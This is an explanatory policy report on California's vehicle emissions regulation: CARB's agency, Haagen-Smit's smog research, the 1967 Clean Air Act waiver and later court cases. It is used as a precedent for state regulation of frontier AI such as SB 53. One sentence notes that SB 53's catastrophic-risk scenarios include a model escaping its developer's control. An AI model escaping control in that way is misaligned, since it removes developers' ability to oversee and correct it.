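# California's vehicle emissions rules as a precedent for state regulation of frontier AI

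## What California's exemption is and why it is cited for AI

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) is the state agency that sets and enforces vehicle emission standards in California. Federal law bars every other state from writing its own emission standards for new vehicles, but California has had an exemption since 1967. Over the following half-century, other states, the federal government and foreign regulators adopted many of California's standards. California has now begun to pass laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some members of Congress want to override them. Both sides of that dispute base arguments on California's record of making rules that the rest of the country ends up following, a record that began with cars.

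### The agency

On August 30, 1967, Governor Ronald Reagan approved the act that created the California Air Resources Board (CARB). According to CARB's *History*, the act merged two older state bodies, the Bureau of Air Sanitation and the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board. CARB works mostly on vehicles, but it also regulates fuels and consumer products, and a 2006 law put it in charge of the state's main greenhouse gas programs. According to CARB's *About* page, three levels of government regulate air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets nationwide standards, CARB sets stricter ones for sources found throughout the state, such as vehicle engines, and 35 local districts regulate businesses and fixed sites, such as dry cleaners.

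The board has 16 members, 14 of whom vote. The governor appoints 12 of them with the state Senate's consent: six who serve on local air districts, four experts and two members of the public. Each chamber of the legislature appoints one voting member, to represent communities that bear a heavy share of the pollution, and one nonvoting legislator. The California Legislature's *Health and Safety Code section 39510* reserves one of the expert seats for a person with training and experience in automotive engineering. Only the chair, whom the governor picks from among the members, works full time. Voting members serve six-year terms, and according to the California Air Resources Board's *Board Appointments, Qualifications, and Terms*, whoever appointed them cannot replace them mid-term unless they no longer meet the seat's requirements.

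A CARB rule normally starts with the legislature, which can write detailed requirements into a law or set a goal and leave the details to the board. In 2002, for example, legislators ordered the "maximum feasible and cost-effective reduction" of greenhouse gases from passenger vehicles, and CARB finished turning that goal into regulations in September 2004. The board develops the rules in public proceedings, a separate state office checks them against the original law, and the vehicle standards then go to the EPA.

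The agency had about 1,893 filled positions in the 2024-25 budget year and 2,129 authorized for the following year, according to the California Department of Finance's *Environmental Protection* staffing tables. Around 150 of the filled positions were in the vehicle laboratory, 117 in the division that approves new models for sale, and 188 in enforcement. The tables list about 318 air resources engineers and 28 lawyers, as well as six heavy-truck drivers at the laboratory. More than half of the agency's regular positions for 2025-26 belong to the vehicle program, according to the department.

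CARB spent $995 million in 2024-25, plus about $9 million of federal funds, according to the California Department of Finance's *Schedule 9 at 2026 Budget Act Comparative Statement of Expenditures* (2026). Of the $995 million, $480 million was "local assistance", which is mostly grants that CARB passes on to others, for example to help replace old vehicles. Running the agency cost about $515 million, which is the better measure of what a regulator of this kind costs. The total varies from year to year because the grants do, and is estimated at $1.36 billion for 2025-26 and $1.24 billion for 2026-27. Very little of the money comes from the state's general fund. Special funds, which the state sets aside for particular purposes, supplied $937 million of the 2024-25 total.

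### What the exemption is an exemption from

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which federal law prevails when the two conflict. Congress decides how much state law to preempt, and the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) lists four options. Congress can bar states from regulating an entire field, preempt only state laws that conflict with federal law, leave states free to regulate, or bar state regulation but let states apply for a waiver.

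How much a federal rule limits states depends on whether it is a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, as the federal minimum wage does, while a ceiling stops them from setting stricter rules. Companies that sell nationwide tend to prefer ceilings, because under a floor they could still face fifty sets of stricter rules.

On its own, section 209 of the Clean Air Act bars 49 states from adopting "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new motor vehicles, even a lenient one. The ban was meant to spare automakers a patchwork of state programs. States can still regulate how people use vehicles that are already registered. California may set its own standards for new vehicles so long as they are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones.

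Section 209 also bars states from requiring certification, which is the regulator's approval, based on prescribed tests, that a vehicle model needs before it can be sold. Vehicle regulation relies heavily on certification. A limit on grams of pollutant per mile has little effect until someone measures a car's tailpipe emissions in a fixed test, and manufacturers take the result seriously because a model that fails can't be sold. CARB checks automakers' compliance at its own laboratory in Riverside, east of Los Angeles.

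Some of the best-known rules from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) were technology-forcing standards, which existing products cannot meet and which are set to make industry develop the means to meet them. This approach is risky because if engineers cannot reach the target by the deadline, the regulator has to back down or keep cars off the market. Its staff must therefore know enough about engines to tell whether a manufacturer is unable to comply or just unwilling. CARB's *Pollution standards authorized by the California waiver* gives the example of the catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust gases and that automakers first had to fit on 1975 models. It also credits CARB's vehicle rules with making the average new car more than 99 percent cleaner, in smog-forming pollution, than a car from the 1970s. That is the agency's own account, and federal limits were also tightening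 over the same period.

A waiver is an EPA decision that lifts preemption for a particular set of California vehicle standards. California cannot enforce those standards until the EPA grants the waiver. Other states may then adopt identical standards.

The EPA must grant California's waiver request unless it finds one of a few grounds for refusal listed in the statute, and California has received more than 100 waivers. Section 177 of the Clean Air Act lets other states copy California's standards but requires them to give manufacturers at least two years' lead time, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new light-duty vehicle registrations nationally and about a quarter of heavy-duty ones. The arrangement is now in doubt. Congress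 voted in 2025 to cancel the waivers behind California's newest car and truck standards, and CARB responded with emergency rules meant to restore its earlier standards during litigation, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Why states have turned to AI

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers need a definition that a court can apply, and capability is hard to define in a statute, so they usually use the amount of computing power used in training as a proxy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

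SB 53 deals with catastrophes, not everyday harms such as biased hiring software. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The scenarios it covers include a model escaping its developer's control. Supporters of an earlier California bill worried about large-scale automated cyberattacks and new biological weapons.

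States took up frontier AI regulation because Congress did not, though it is not an obvious job for a state. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) pointed out that nearly all federal action up to then had come from the executive branch, whose powers to regulate are limited, and that Congress had introduced many bills and held many hearings but passed no law. Congress has still not passed a law regulating frontier AI.

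California has particular reasons to regulate AI first. Brookings counted 32 of *Forbes*' top 50 AI companies in the state, which also produces 14.5 percent of US economic output. One party controls the legislature and the governor's office, so bills are less likely to stall. Even so, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the more ambitious SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is a lighter law that leaves companies to fill in many of the requirements as they work out best practices, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York has since passed a close copy, and legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois have taken up similar bills. Republicans in Congress are pressing for a federal override.

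### The argument from precedent

If California did this for cars, the thought goes, it can do it for AI. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. A state agency can acquire technical expertise equal to that of the industry it regulates.
2. A state with a large enough market can make its rules national.
3. Federal law can accommodate a state that moves ahead of the rest of the country.
4. Frontier AI is similar enough to the car industry for the same approach to work.

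The history of vehicle regulation can confirm or undermine every premise except the last. A person could accept all of that history and still think AI is a different kind of problem.

CARB's laboratory and its 300-odd engineers are good evidence that a state can build a serious technical agency, but weaker evidence that it could do so quickly, since CARB has had more than fifty years. An AI regulator would probably also struggle to hire people whom frontier developers want if it paid on the state's scale for air resources engineers, which runs from $6,299 to $11,798 a month.

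The claim about market size covers two mechanisms. First, a manufacturer may decide that building one car for the whole country is cheaper than building two, which makes California's rule a de facto national standard even though nobody else voted for it. The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the way a large, strict jurisdiction raises standards elsewhere. Second, other states can legally copy California's rules, but only because Congress allowed it in section 177. Congress also required the copies to be identical, so automakers face at most two sets of standards. AI has no such requirement. New York can imitate SB 53 without permission from Congress and change whatever it likes, which brings back the patchwork of state rules that section 209 was meant to prevent.

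The Clean Air Act shows that Congress can let one state regulate ahead of the others, and the 2025 votes show that a later Congress can try to withdraw that permission. California's AI laws have no equivalent of the exemption in section 209. They need no waiver at present because no federal statute on frontier AI displaces them, but if Congress passed such a statute, they would have no existing exemption to rely on.

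The hardest of the four to judge is whether AI is similar enough to vehicle emissions. No test for whether a model could help someone build a weapon is as well established as the laboratory measurement of exhaust.

The Brookings commentary is fairly representative of the advocates. It makes much the same case as the argument above, but relies on California's privacy law and its law on the security of internet-connected devices, and never mentions CARB. It argues that a California law need only be better than having no federal law, and that the state's rules often spread to other jurisdictions anyway. It also acknowledges that companies might leave the California market, and that courts might strike down a far-reaching law under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits state laws burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted. A state law can also impede a federal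 one. In 2022, Californians in Congress helped to hold up a national privacy bill because they feared it would weaken their state's existing protections. Part of the Brookings case has since weakened, because the governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill it held up as a model, even though he belonged to the same party as the legislators who passed it.

The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, from August 2025, presents the opposing view. R Street, a free-market think tank, is worried precisely because California's rules do spread. It wants Congress to set national rules before one legislature's preferences become the default for everyone. It also doubts that state and local bodies have the capacity for such technical work, and cites Colorado's delays in implementing its own AI law. Its cost figures are less convincing for frontier AI. R Street notes that a small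 change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, a real burden for a startup with about $55,000 a month to spend, but a startup of that size is nowhere near training a model with 10^26 operations.

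## Smog research and the first state vehicle standards, 1943 to 1970

When smog became a serious nuisance in Los Angeles in 1943, nobody had shown that cars caused it. By 1964 California had a tested chemical explanation, numerical limits on exhaust and a public board that checked equipment against those limits. Congress authorized national limits only in 1965, and they began with 1968 models. For much of that time the state government knew rather little about exhaust. The people who understood it worked for Los Angeles County and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and the state acquired their knowledge later.

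### The county's first guesses

Los Angeles lies in a basin where warm air often sits above cooler air and traps pollution beneath it. An oral history from Caltech (2003) links the first smog to a wartime plant that opened in 1943 to make butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The county had an air pollution control district by 1947.

The district started with visible pollutants, such as smoke from burning oil and rubbish, and with sulfur dioxide, about 600 tons of which entered the air every day. But none of these seemed strong enough to sting eyes and damage crops the way smog did, according to a 1953 legislative report that the carmakers later reprinted in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971). Investigators then found more than 50 other substances in the air. The most important were hydrocarbons, the compounds of hydrogen and carbon that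 make up gasoline. This was puzzling because gasoline vapor alone appeared harmless.

### Haagen-Smit's experiments

Arie Haagen-Smit, a Caltech chemist who studied flavors, worked out how the smog formed. He had been distilling the essence of pineapple from several tons of fruit. In 1948 he applied the same technique to several hundred cubic feet of smoggy air, about as much as a person breathes in a day, according to Caltech's *Arie Jan Haagen-Smit* (1969). He got a few ounces of liquid, mostly water, containing aldehydes, acids and organic peroxides. Nobody had reported these compounds as significant air pollutants before, and their presence suggested that something was oxidizing the hydrocarbons in the air. In 1950 he took a year's leave to test the idea in a laboratory that the county district had equipped for him, according to Caltech's *Fifty Years of Clearing the Skies*.

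In *The Control of Air Pollution in Los Angeles* (1954), Haagen-Smit described exposing plants to gasoline vapor and nitrogen dioxide in sunlight. The plants developed the damage that local farmers knew, which looks different from sulfur dioxide damage. Gasoline vapor mixed with ozone produced the same damage in the dark, so he looked for a connection between the two mixtures and found that sunlight acting on organic vapors and nitrogen dioxide makes ozone. This reaction also explained why the air in severe smog held 0.5 parts per million (ppm) of ozone, twenty times the level in the countryside, even though no local industry released nearly that much.

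The reaction starts when sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a single oxygen atom. The oxygen atom readily reacts with the hydrocarbons, and the reactions that follow produce ozone and the compounds that irritate the eyes. Production stops without sunlight, so the readings in Pasadena rose after sunrise, usually peaked at one or two in the afternoon and fell almost to zero at night.

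Next he measured how much of each ingredient the reaction needed. He put known amounts of a hydrocarbon and nitrogen dioxide under artificial light and measured the ozone, either chemically or by timing how long a standard piece of rubber took to crack. Outdoors, the rubber began to crack within about four minutes in bad smog and took an hour or more on a clear day. With 3 ppm of hydrocarbon, ozone formation peaked at about 2 ppm of nitrogen dioxide and nearly stopped at 5 ppm. Los Angeles smog, with 1 to 2 ppm of hydrocarbons and 0.4 to 0.8 ppm of nitrogen dioxide, was within the range that produced ozone. The exhaust of a cruising car contained about 600 ppm of each, so it entered that range once the air had diluted it 600 to 1.

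At the concentrations found in smog, ozone was proportional to the hydrocarbon concentration multiplied by the nitrogen dioxide concentration. If both rose by 20 percent, ozone rose by 44 percent, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. By the same rule, if the city's air held 2 ppm of hydrocarbons and 0.4 ppm of nitrogen dioxide, halving the hydrocarbons would bring ozone just below the level that irritated eyes. With 0.8 ppm of nitrogen dioxide, hydrocarbons would have to fall by 75 percent.

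His estimates also shifted attention from refineries to cars. By then the oil industry was recovering about 400 tons of hydrocarbons a day and still losing about 250, while cars emitted about 1,000 tons.

### How the dispute ended

Oil companies and carmakers quickly criticized the finding, according to InsideClimate News' *For Oil Industry, Clean Air Fight Was Dress Rehearsal for Climate Denial*. They also paid for research at the Stanford Research Institute, which hired the chemist Harold Johnston. Johnston later recalled that his job was to overthrow the theory entirely. "I rapidly concluded that Haagen-Smit was a genius," he said in an oral history quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ, 2016). The institute's work ultimately confirmed that motor fuel helped create the smog, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Arie Jan Haagen-Smit and the history of smog*.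 This result was hard for industry to dismiss because industry had funded the research.

Haagen-Smit's side nearly made a costly mistake of its own. His 1954 article included county measurements suggesting that cars released 62 percent of their hydrocarbons while slowing down. That pointed to a cheap remedy, a valve to cut off fuel during deceleration. The district kept taking measurements after it had won the main argument, and with better instruments it found that deceleration accounted for less than a quarter of the problem. Fitting the valve to the county's three million cars would have taken two or three years, and a 1959 legislative report reprinted by General Motors concluded that it would have been "a major blunder". Any effective control had to go in the exhaust system, which was much harder.

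The carmakers had set up a joint research program in 1953 and said it cost them about $1 million a year. In 1959 the district's witnesses all praised the carmakers' cooperation, in contrast to what the federal government alleged ten years later.

### The 1960 law and its trigger

Los Angeles County's lawyers asked Congress in 1954 to make manufacturers fit exhaust controls. *Control of Automobile Emissions*, an article by two of those lawyers, Kennedy and Weekes, records one objection, that a rancher in Wyoming or Montana would have little use for an expensive device. California acted before Congress did, and in 1959 its legislature told the state's public health director to set exhaust limits that would protect health and prevent irritation. The standards allowed 275 ppm of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. They bound nobody on their own, and the state's attorney general concluded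 that they served only as a guide for approving control devices.

A 1960 law gave that task to a new Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board, made up of the heads of four state departments and nine people chosen by the governor. No one had to install a device until the board had certified two that met the limits. Every new car sold in the state would then need one within a year, and used cars in smoggy counties would follow on a fixed schedule.

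The attorney general thought the two-device requirement was meant to encourage research, since 44 devices were in development, and to keep prices down through competition. Opponents replied that if the country had held back the Salk polio vaccine until a rival appeared, many more children would have caught polio. They had a point, because a single device, however good, would not have triggered a mandate. But the requirement did remove the carmakers' veto, because any two outside firms with working devices could start the countdown to a mandate, and they stood to gain a compulsory market.

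After six months, the board had only an executive officer, an assistant, one supervising engineer and some clerical help, according to the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961). It was recruiting specialists in chemical and automotive engineering but said it had no plans to create a large agency. It rented the county district's automotive laboratory for testing on a six-month contract and relied on a panel of advisers that included carmakers, oil companies and device manufacturers. Applicants had to submit their own test data, which the board then checked. The board refused to do development work for them.

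### What happened in 1964

The first controls reduced the unburned fuel escaping from the crankcase, the housing under the engine. Carmakers fitted them voluntarily on 1961 models sold in California. The state then told owners of used cars to install them too, and by August 1964 the board had received more than 20,000 complaints about some four million devices. Many alleged engine damage, but the board mostly blamed mechanics. In 1965 the legislature suspended the penalties and then narrowed the requirement. A legislative committee noted that new cars designed around a device did not have the same problems, which was a good reason to focus on controls installed at the factory.

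On June 17, 1964, the board approved four exhaust systems, three of them catalytic converters and one an afterburner, which burns off leftover fuel with a flame. All four came from independent manufacturers, including American Machine and Foundry, W. R. Grace and American Cyanamid. The approvals made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The board's staff had recommended the afterburner even though it lacked adequate durability data beyond 12,000 miles, had no final warranty and might cost more than expected.

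Eight weeks later, on August 12, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the board that they would meet the limits themselves on most 1966 models. The usual explanation is that competition from outsiders pushed them to do it, and the dates of their applications mostly support this. Ford applied for approval in September 1964, and General Motors and American Motors applied in October. But Chrysler had applied in July 1963, nearly a year before the board approved anyone else's exhaust system, so at least one company was already well advanced.

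The carmakers' systems adjusted the engine or pumped air into the exhaust, and they displaced the independents' devices almost at once. In September 1965 the board restricted the independents' certificates because it doubted that their devices would still meet the limits after a year without annual maintenance, which the legislature had decided not to require. The afterburner cost about $85 to $90, so a price cap of $65 kept it out of the used-car market. The trigger had worked, but the firms that set it off got very little for their investment, so others would have had reason to hesitate before trying the same thing.

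By 1967 more than 1.5 million California cars had pollution controls, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association for companies that make such controls. But the first limits left out nitrogen oxides, one of the two ingredients of smog Haagen-Smit had identified, because in 1954 nobody knew a satisfactory way to control them. Burning fuel more completely, the main way to cut the two pollutants the limits did cover, also made nitrogen oxides harder to reduce.

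### The antitrust case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to hold back pollution controls since 1953. According to TIME's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, the government alleged that they could have fitted crankcase controls nationwide a year earlier but agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives had lied when they called exhaust controls on all 1966 models "technologically impossible", and that the companies had used a patent-sharing agreement to limit what they paid outside inventors. The carmakers denied all the allegations.

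The two sides settled the case before trial after eight months of negotiation, and the court approved the terms in October 1969. A grand jury had earlier spent eighteen months on the matter without returning an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969). The companies admitted no wrongdoing, but the settlement barred them from sharing confidential emission technology and from taking a joint position before regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). Los Angeles County and several states and cities had tried to block the deal because a government victory at trial would have helped them claim damages.

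Fifteen states then sued the carmakers in the Supreme Court, and other plaintiffs sued in lower courts. The lower-court plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a 1973 ruling. The conspiracy therefore remains an allegation. The events of 1964 are consistent with it, but also with companies that had been working on the problem and finished when given a deadline. Either way, a regulator that had to rely on the industry's account of what was possible would have waited longer.

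### CARB and its laboratory

The 1967 act that created CARB gave it both the health department's job of setting limits and the old board's job of approving devices. The two-device rule lost its purpose, but some of its wording survived in the new act, which Kennedy and Weekes called a "vestigial appendage". California's federal exemption dates from the same year, but CARB's powers were still limited. A state appeals court ruled in 1973 that it could regulate vehicles but not the composition of fuel, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Air Resources Bd* (1973).

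Governor Reagan appointed Haagen-Smit to lead the new agency in 1968. The agency inherited the old board's vehicle laboratory in Los Angeles and its scientists and engineers, according to CARB (2023). It opened a larger laboratory in nearby El Monte in 1973. The table shows how the agency grew. The figures for around 1990 come from *Regulatory Agency Action* (1990), a survey in a California law journal, and from *California Air Resources Board*, a budget notice in an air pollution journal.

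| Date | Staff | Annual budget | Main vehicle laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1960 (predecessor board) | Three, plus clerical help | No figure | County laboratory, under contract |
| Early 1969 | About 100 | No figure | Los Angeles |
| Around 1990 | Over 400 | $75.9 million (proposed) | El Monte |
| 2024-25 | About 1,893 | About $515 million, excluding grants | Riverside |

The budgets are not adjusted for inflation, and by 2024 the agency had many more duties, including greenhouse gases. Even so, the agency took about twenty years to grow from 100 people to 400.

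### Why the expertise lasted

Control over the test probably mattered most at the start, before the state had much of a laboratory. According to its resolutions, the old board accepted three device makers' laboratories in 1963 as qualified to test exhaust equipment. One of the makers was Norris-Thermador, whose own system the board approved the next year. The board later accepted Rover's laboratory in England. The state kept the power to write the test procedure and decide who had passed, so when the legislature ruled out compulsory maintenance in 1965, the board could respond by demanding tougher tests.

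Having its own laboratory let the state check what manufacturers told it and discover what they had not disclosed. Engineers at the El Monte laboratory helped expose Volkswagen's diesel cheating in 2015, more than forty years after the building opened. Its replacement in Riverside cost $419 million, including $108 million for specialized equipment, according to DieselNet's *CARB dedicates new emission testing center in Riverside* (2021).

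Universities supplied science that the state would have struggled to produce itself. Caltech employed Haagen-Smit throughout his smog research, and he was still a professor there when he took over CARB. He also consulted for the car industry and a power company. CARB's new laboratory stands on land provided by the University of California, Riverside (Ghori, 2021, *High-tech air quality research center dedicated in Riverside*).

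Long experience also helped, though the evidence for this is thinner. Haagen-Smit had studied smog for twenty years when he became chairman, and the engineers who came with the old laboratory already knew how to test cars. A new agency that had to recruit everyone from the companies it regulated would have started from a weaker position.

Funding is the hardest factor to judge for the early years. Special funds now pay for most of CARB's work, which partly protects it from swings in the state's general budget. Its budget also grew when legislators gave it more to do. The $75.9 million proposed around 1990 was a one-year increase of 17.8 percent, mostly to carry out new clean air laws. The Riverside laboratory needed that kind of financial commitment, since CARB says planning the building took more than a decade.

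## The 1967 exemption and the waiver test

When Congress authorized federal limits on car exhaust in 1965, it left the states free to set their own. California already had limits taking effect with 1966 models, and carmakers feared that other states would follow with different ones. Each new standard could require them to design and test another version of the same car and ship it to the right dealers. The industry wanted a single federal standard, and it got most of what it wanted in the Air Quality Act of 1967, which is now part of the Clean Air Act.

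### The bargain of 1967

Even if every state had copied the federal limits, the carmakers' problem would have remained, because fifty agencies could have run their own tests and reached, in the words of the House committee's 1967 report, "different answers to identical questions". This is presumably why the act barred states from certifying new cars as well as from setting standards for them.

Congress at first leaned toward barring all 50 states from setting their own vehicle emissions standards, but California's delegation negotiated an exception, according to the Congressional Research Service. The delegation argued that the state's air was unusually bad. The House committee agreed that in 15 years of debate only California had shown circumstances different enough to justify stricter limits, though it added that this might change. The Californians also presented their state as a testing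 ground. Representative John Moss called it "a unique laboratory", and Senator George Murphy said the whole country would benefit from its research, according to EPA's *California State Motor Vehicle and Engine Pollution Control Standards* (2024). This argument gave members from other states a reason to vote for an exemption that their own states would not get.

The act allows a waiver for any state that had adopted emission standards for new vehicles, "other than crankcase emission standards", before March 30, 1966. California, which the act does not name, had adopted exhaust standards in 1964, and no other state had any by the cutoff. The crankcase exception excluded states that had regulated only crankcase emissions, which were easier to control. The cutoff had passed about 20 months before the act became law, so no other state could adopt standards in time to qualify.

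In 1990 Congress extended the arrangement to off-road engines, this time referring to California by name, according to *State standards*, the current text of section 209 in the U.S. Code. Congress also barred California from regulating some engines, including new locomotives and smaller engines for farm and construction equipment.

Carmakers had feared 51 standards and asked for one. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to the EPA's national rules, remarked that they had ended up with two.

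### Why Congress rewrote the test in 1977

Under the original waiver test, the federal government had to grant California's request unless it found that the state did not need stricter standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that California's program conflicted with federal requirements on technical feasibility and certification. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), every California limit had to be at least as strict as the federal one. A car built for California was therefore legal everywhere. Some manufacturers sold their California models only in the western states, and others sold them nationwide.

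This arrangement stopped working when California wanted a tighter limit on nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog that it considered a more urgent problem than carbon monoxide. The control devices of the 1970s could not meet both that limit and the federal carbon monoxide limit, and the 1967 wording did not allow the state to relax the carbon monoxide limit in order to tighten the one for nitrogen oxides.

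The 1977 amendments let California accept a looser limit on one pollutant in exchange for a stricter limit on another. Its standards now had to be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", meaning taken together. For 1983 models, California's main standards allowed 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, compared with 1.0 under the federal standard, and 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide, compared with 3.4. These standards would have failed the old test because the carbon monoxide limit was about twice the federal one.

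Congress also let California itself determine whether its package of standards is protective enough compared with the federal ones. The EPA can reject that finding only if it is "arbitrary and capricious," meaning it lacks a reasoned basis. The House committee wanted the state to have the "broadest possible discretion" and said the EPA would need clear and compelling evidence that California had acted unreasonably.

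The EPA had already shown some of this deference. In 1975 the head of the agency wrote that he would feel bound to approve a California approach that he might be unable to adopt nationally. Congress knew the agency handled waiver requests this way and chose to strengthen the practice. The same amendments let other states adopt California's standards, under section 177.

Under the new test, a car could meet California's standards but fail the federal carbon monoxide limit, which would have made it illegal to sell anywhere in the country. Congress solved this by treating a car "to which State standards apply" as meeting the federal standards if it met California's. Ford then asked to sell its California cars nationwide, saying they would be cheaper and use less fuel than its federal models, but the EPA refused.

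In 1979 the D.C. Circuit sided with the EPA by two votes to one. The majority held that California's standards apply only to cars meant for sale in California or in states that had adopted those standards. California had designed its standards for its own air, and no federal official had examined whether they would suit the other 49 states. Judge George MacKinnon dissented, pointing out that the EPA had just accepted California's standards as equally protective overall. He thought Congress would have been explicit if it had meant to end nationwide sales. The majority conceded that California might have come up with "a better mousetrap" and that Congress perhaps should have provided a way to use it.

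The ruling shows a limit on California's power to set a de facto national standard. A carmaker that wants to sell one car nationwide can build it to California's rules only if it also meets every federal limit. That is easy when California's limits are stricter for every pollutant. But in the years when California accepted a looser limit on one pollutant in exchange for a stricter limit on another, the cheapest car that met its rules could exceed a federal limit and be illegal to sell in other states, such as Nevada.

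### The test today

Section 209 bans states and local governments from adopting their own vehicle emissions standards or attempting to enforce them. The ban applies to California too until the EPA waives it. To get a waiver, California must find that its standards, taken together, protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal standards do. The package meets this test automatically if each California standard is at least as strict as its federal counterpart.

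The EPA must give public notice, offer a hearing and then grant the waiver unless it finds one of three grounds for denial. The first is that California was arbitrary and capricious in finding that its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as federal ones. If the state had a reasonable basis for that finding, the EPA must accept it, even if it thinks the state struck the wrong balance between two pollutants.

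The EPA must also deny a waiver if California does not need "such State standards" to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions. Much of the dispute over the section is about whether that phrase refers to the particular standards in the request or to California's vehicle program as a whole. For decades the EPA took it to mean the whole program, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). On that reading, California's conditions must still justify a separate program, and Los Angeles's air has nearly always been enough to show that they do. On the narrower reading, each standard must address a problem particular to California, which is much harder to show for greenhouse gases because they mix throughout the atmosphere. The EPA adopted the narrower reading in 2019 and abandoned it in 2022.

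The 1977 amendment favors the broader reading. A lenient carbon monoxide limit could hardly be necessary, on its own, to deal with extraordinary pollution, so judging every standard separately would undo the trade that Congress had just allowed. But if the need for a separate program justifies every standard in it, this ground for denying a waiver becomes very hard to use against any new standard, and Congress presumably meant it to have some effect.

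Finally, California's standards and enforcement procedures must be consistent with section 202(a), under which the EPA sets federal vehicle standards. Federal standards can take effect only after manufacturers have had enough time to develop and apply the necessary technology, with appropriate consideration of the cost of compliance. California can therefore set technology-forcing standards, but it must give manufacturers realistic time to meet them.

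### Who has to prove what

The D.C. Circuit settled how closely the EPA may examine a California request in *Motor and Equipment Mfrs. Ass'n, Inc. v. E.P.A* (1979), a case about car maintenance. According to the opinion, CARB's staff reported in November 1976 that cars on the road polluted more than the prototypes that had passed certification, and attributed this partly to poor maintenance. Under federal law, buyers who ignored the manufacturer's written maintenance instructions lost part of their emissions warranty, so a long list of required work protected the manufacturer.

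CARB responded in 1977 with a rule that a manufacturer could not require buyers to do more maintenance than it had been allowed to do on its prototype during durability testing. The EPA granted a waiver for the rule in July 1978. General Motors, Chrysler and several trade associations asked the court to overturn the waiver.

The court ruled against the manufacturers. It presumed that California's regulations satisfied the statute and required challengers to prove otherwise. Opponents needed clear and compelling evidence to defeat the state's finding on protectiveness. The court set no general standard of proof for technical feasibility, because the manufacturers' evidence would have failed even under a "more likely than not" standard. Because forecasts about technology are uncertain, the burden of proof matters a great deal, and a well-argued disagreement between CARB's engineers and a carmaker's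 will usually end in a waiver.

The court also agreed with the EPA that opponents' constitutional and antitrust objections fell outside the agency's review, according to ELR's *Motor & Equip. Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA (I)* (1979). The EPA has to consider the cost of compliance, but the court held that this did not include "social costs" such as harm to competition. It classed the maintenance rule as an enforcement procedure for standards that already had a waiver, so the EPA did not have to decide again whether California needed it.

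The EPA still has to consider the evidence and act reasonably, and a court can overturn a waiver if the agency ignores evidence against granting it. But unless the EPA can make one of the findings for denial, its role is what the court called "largely ministerial", and it cannot refuse a waiver because it thinks California has chosen a bad policy.

### A request from start to finish

CARB's Advanced Clean Cars II program tightens limits on smog-forming pollutants and phases in requirements for zero-emission vehicles from model year 2026 to 2035. California completed its rulemaking for the program by the end of November 2022.

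| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 22, 2023 | CARB asks the EPA for a waiver |
| December 26, 2023 | The EPA publishes a notice inviting comments |
| January 10, 2024 | The EPA holds a public hearing |
| February 27, 2024 | Written comments close |
| December 2024 | The EPA grants the waiver |

CARB's request included the regulations, the test procedures, the board's resolutions and a document setting out the legal and technical case. CARB argued that California needed the emissions reductions to meet state and federal air quality standards, to relieve communities near busy roads and to reach the state's goal of carbon neutrality by 2045. Because CARB made this case at the start, opponents had specific claims to disprove.

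State and local governments, health and environmental groups, and companies all sent comments. The EPA refused one commenter's request for an extra month because it considered 64 days long enough. The Center for Environmental Accountability argued that it would be irrational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars of benefits. It also wanted the EPA to count the harm to health from lost income. The EPA answered that it could consider compliance costs when judging consistency with section 202(a), but not indirect social costs or general objections to the policy. Other commenters accused the agency of "hyper-deference" to California. The EPA replied that Congress and the courts had endorsed its approach for decades.

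The EPA then reviewed the grounds for denial and concluded that opponents had not met their burden on any of them. It also considered objections outside the waiver test, including a claim that a federal fuel economy law displaced California's rules.

The process took about 19 months, for standards that started with the 2026 model year. The EPA took more than seven months just to publish its notice, and section 209 sets no deadline for a decision. California has a strong legal position once the EPA considers the merits, but an administration that dislikes a request can leave it unanswered. The state cannot enforce the standards while it waits.

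The EPA's answer on costs also means that no federal official decides whether a California standard is worth its cost. That decision belongs to the state government, which is accountable only to California voters. People in other states may pay some of the cost, and the constitutional case against the exemption starts from this possibility.

### One state and the other 49

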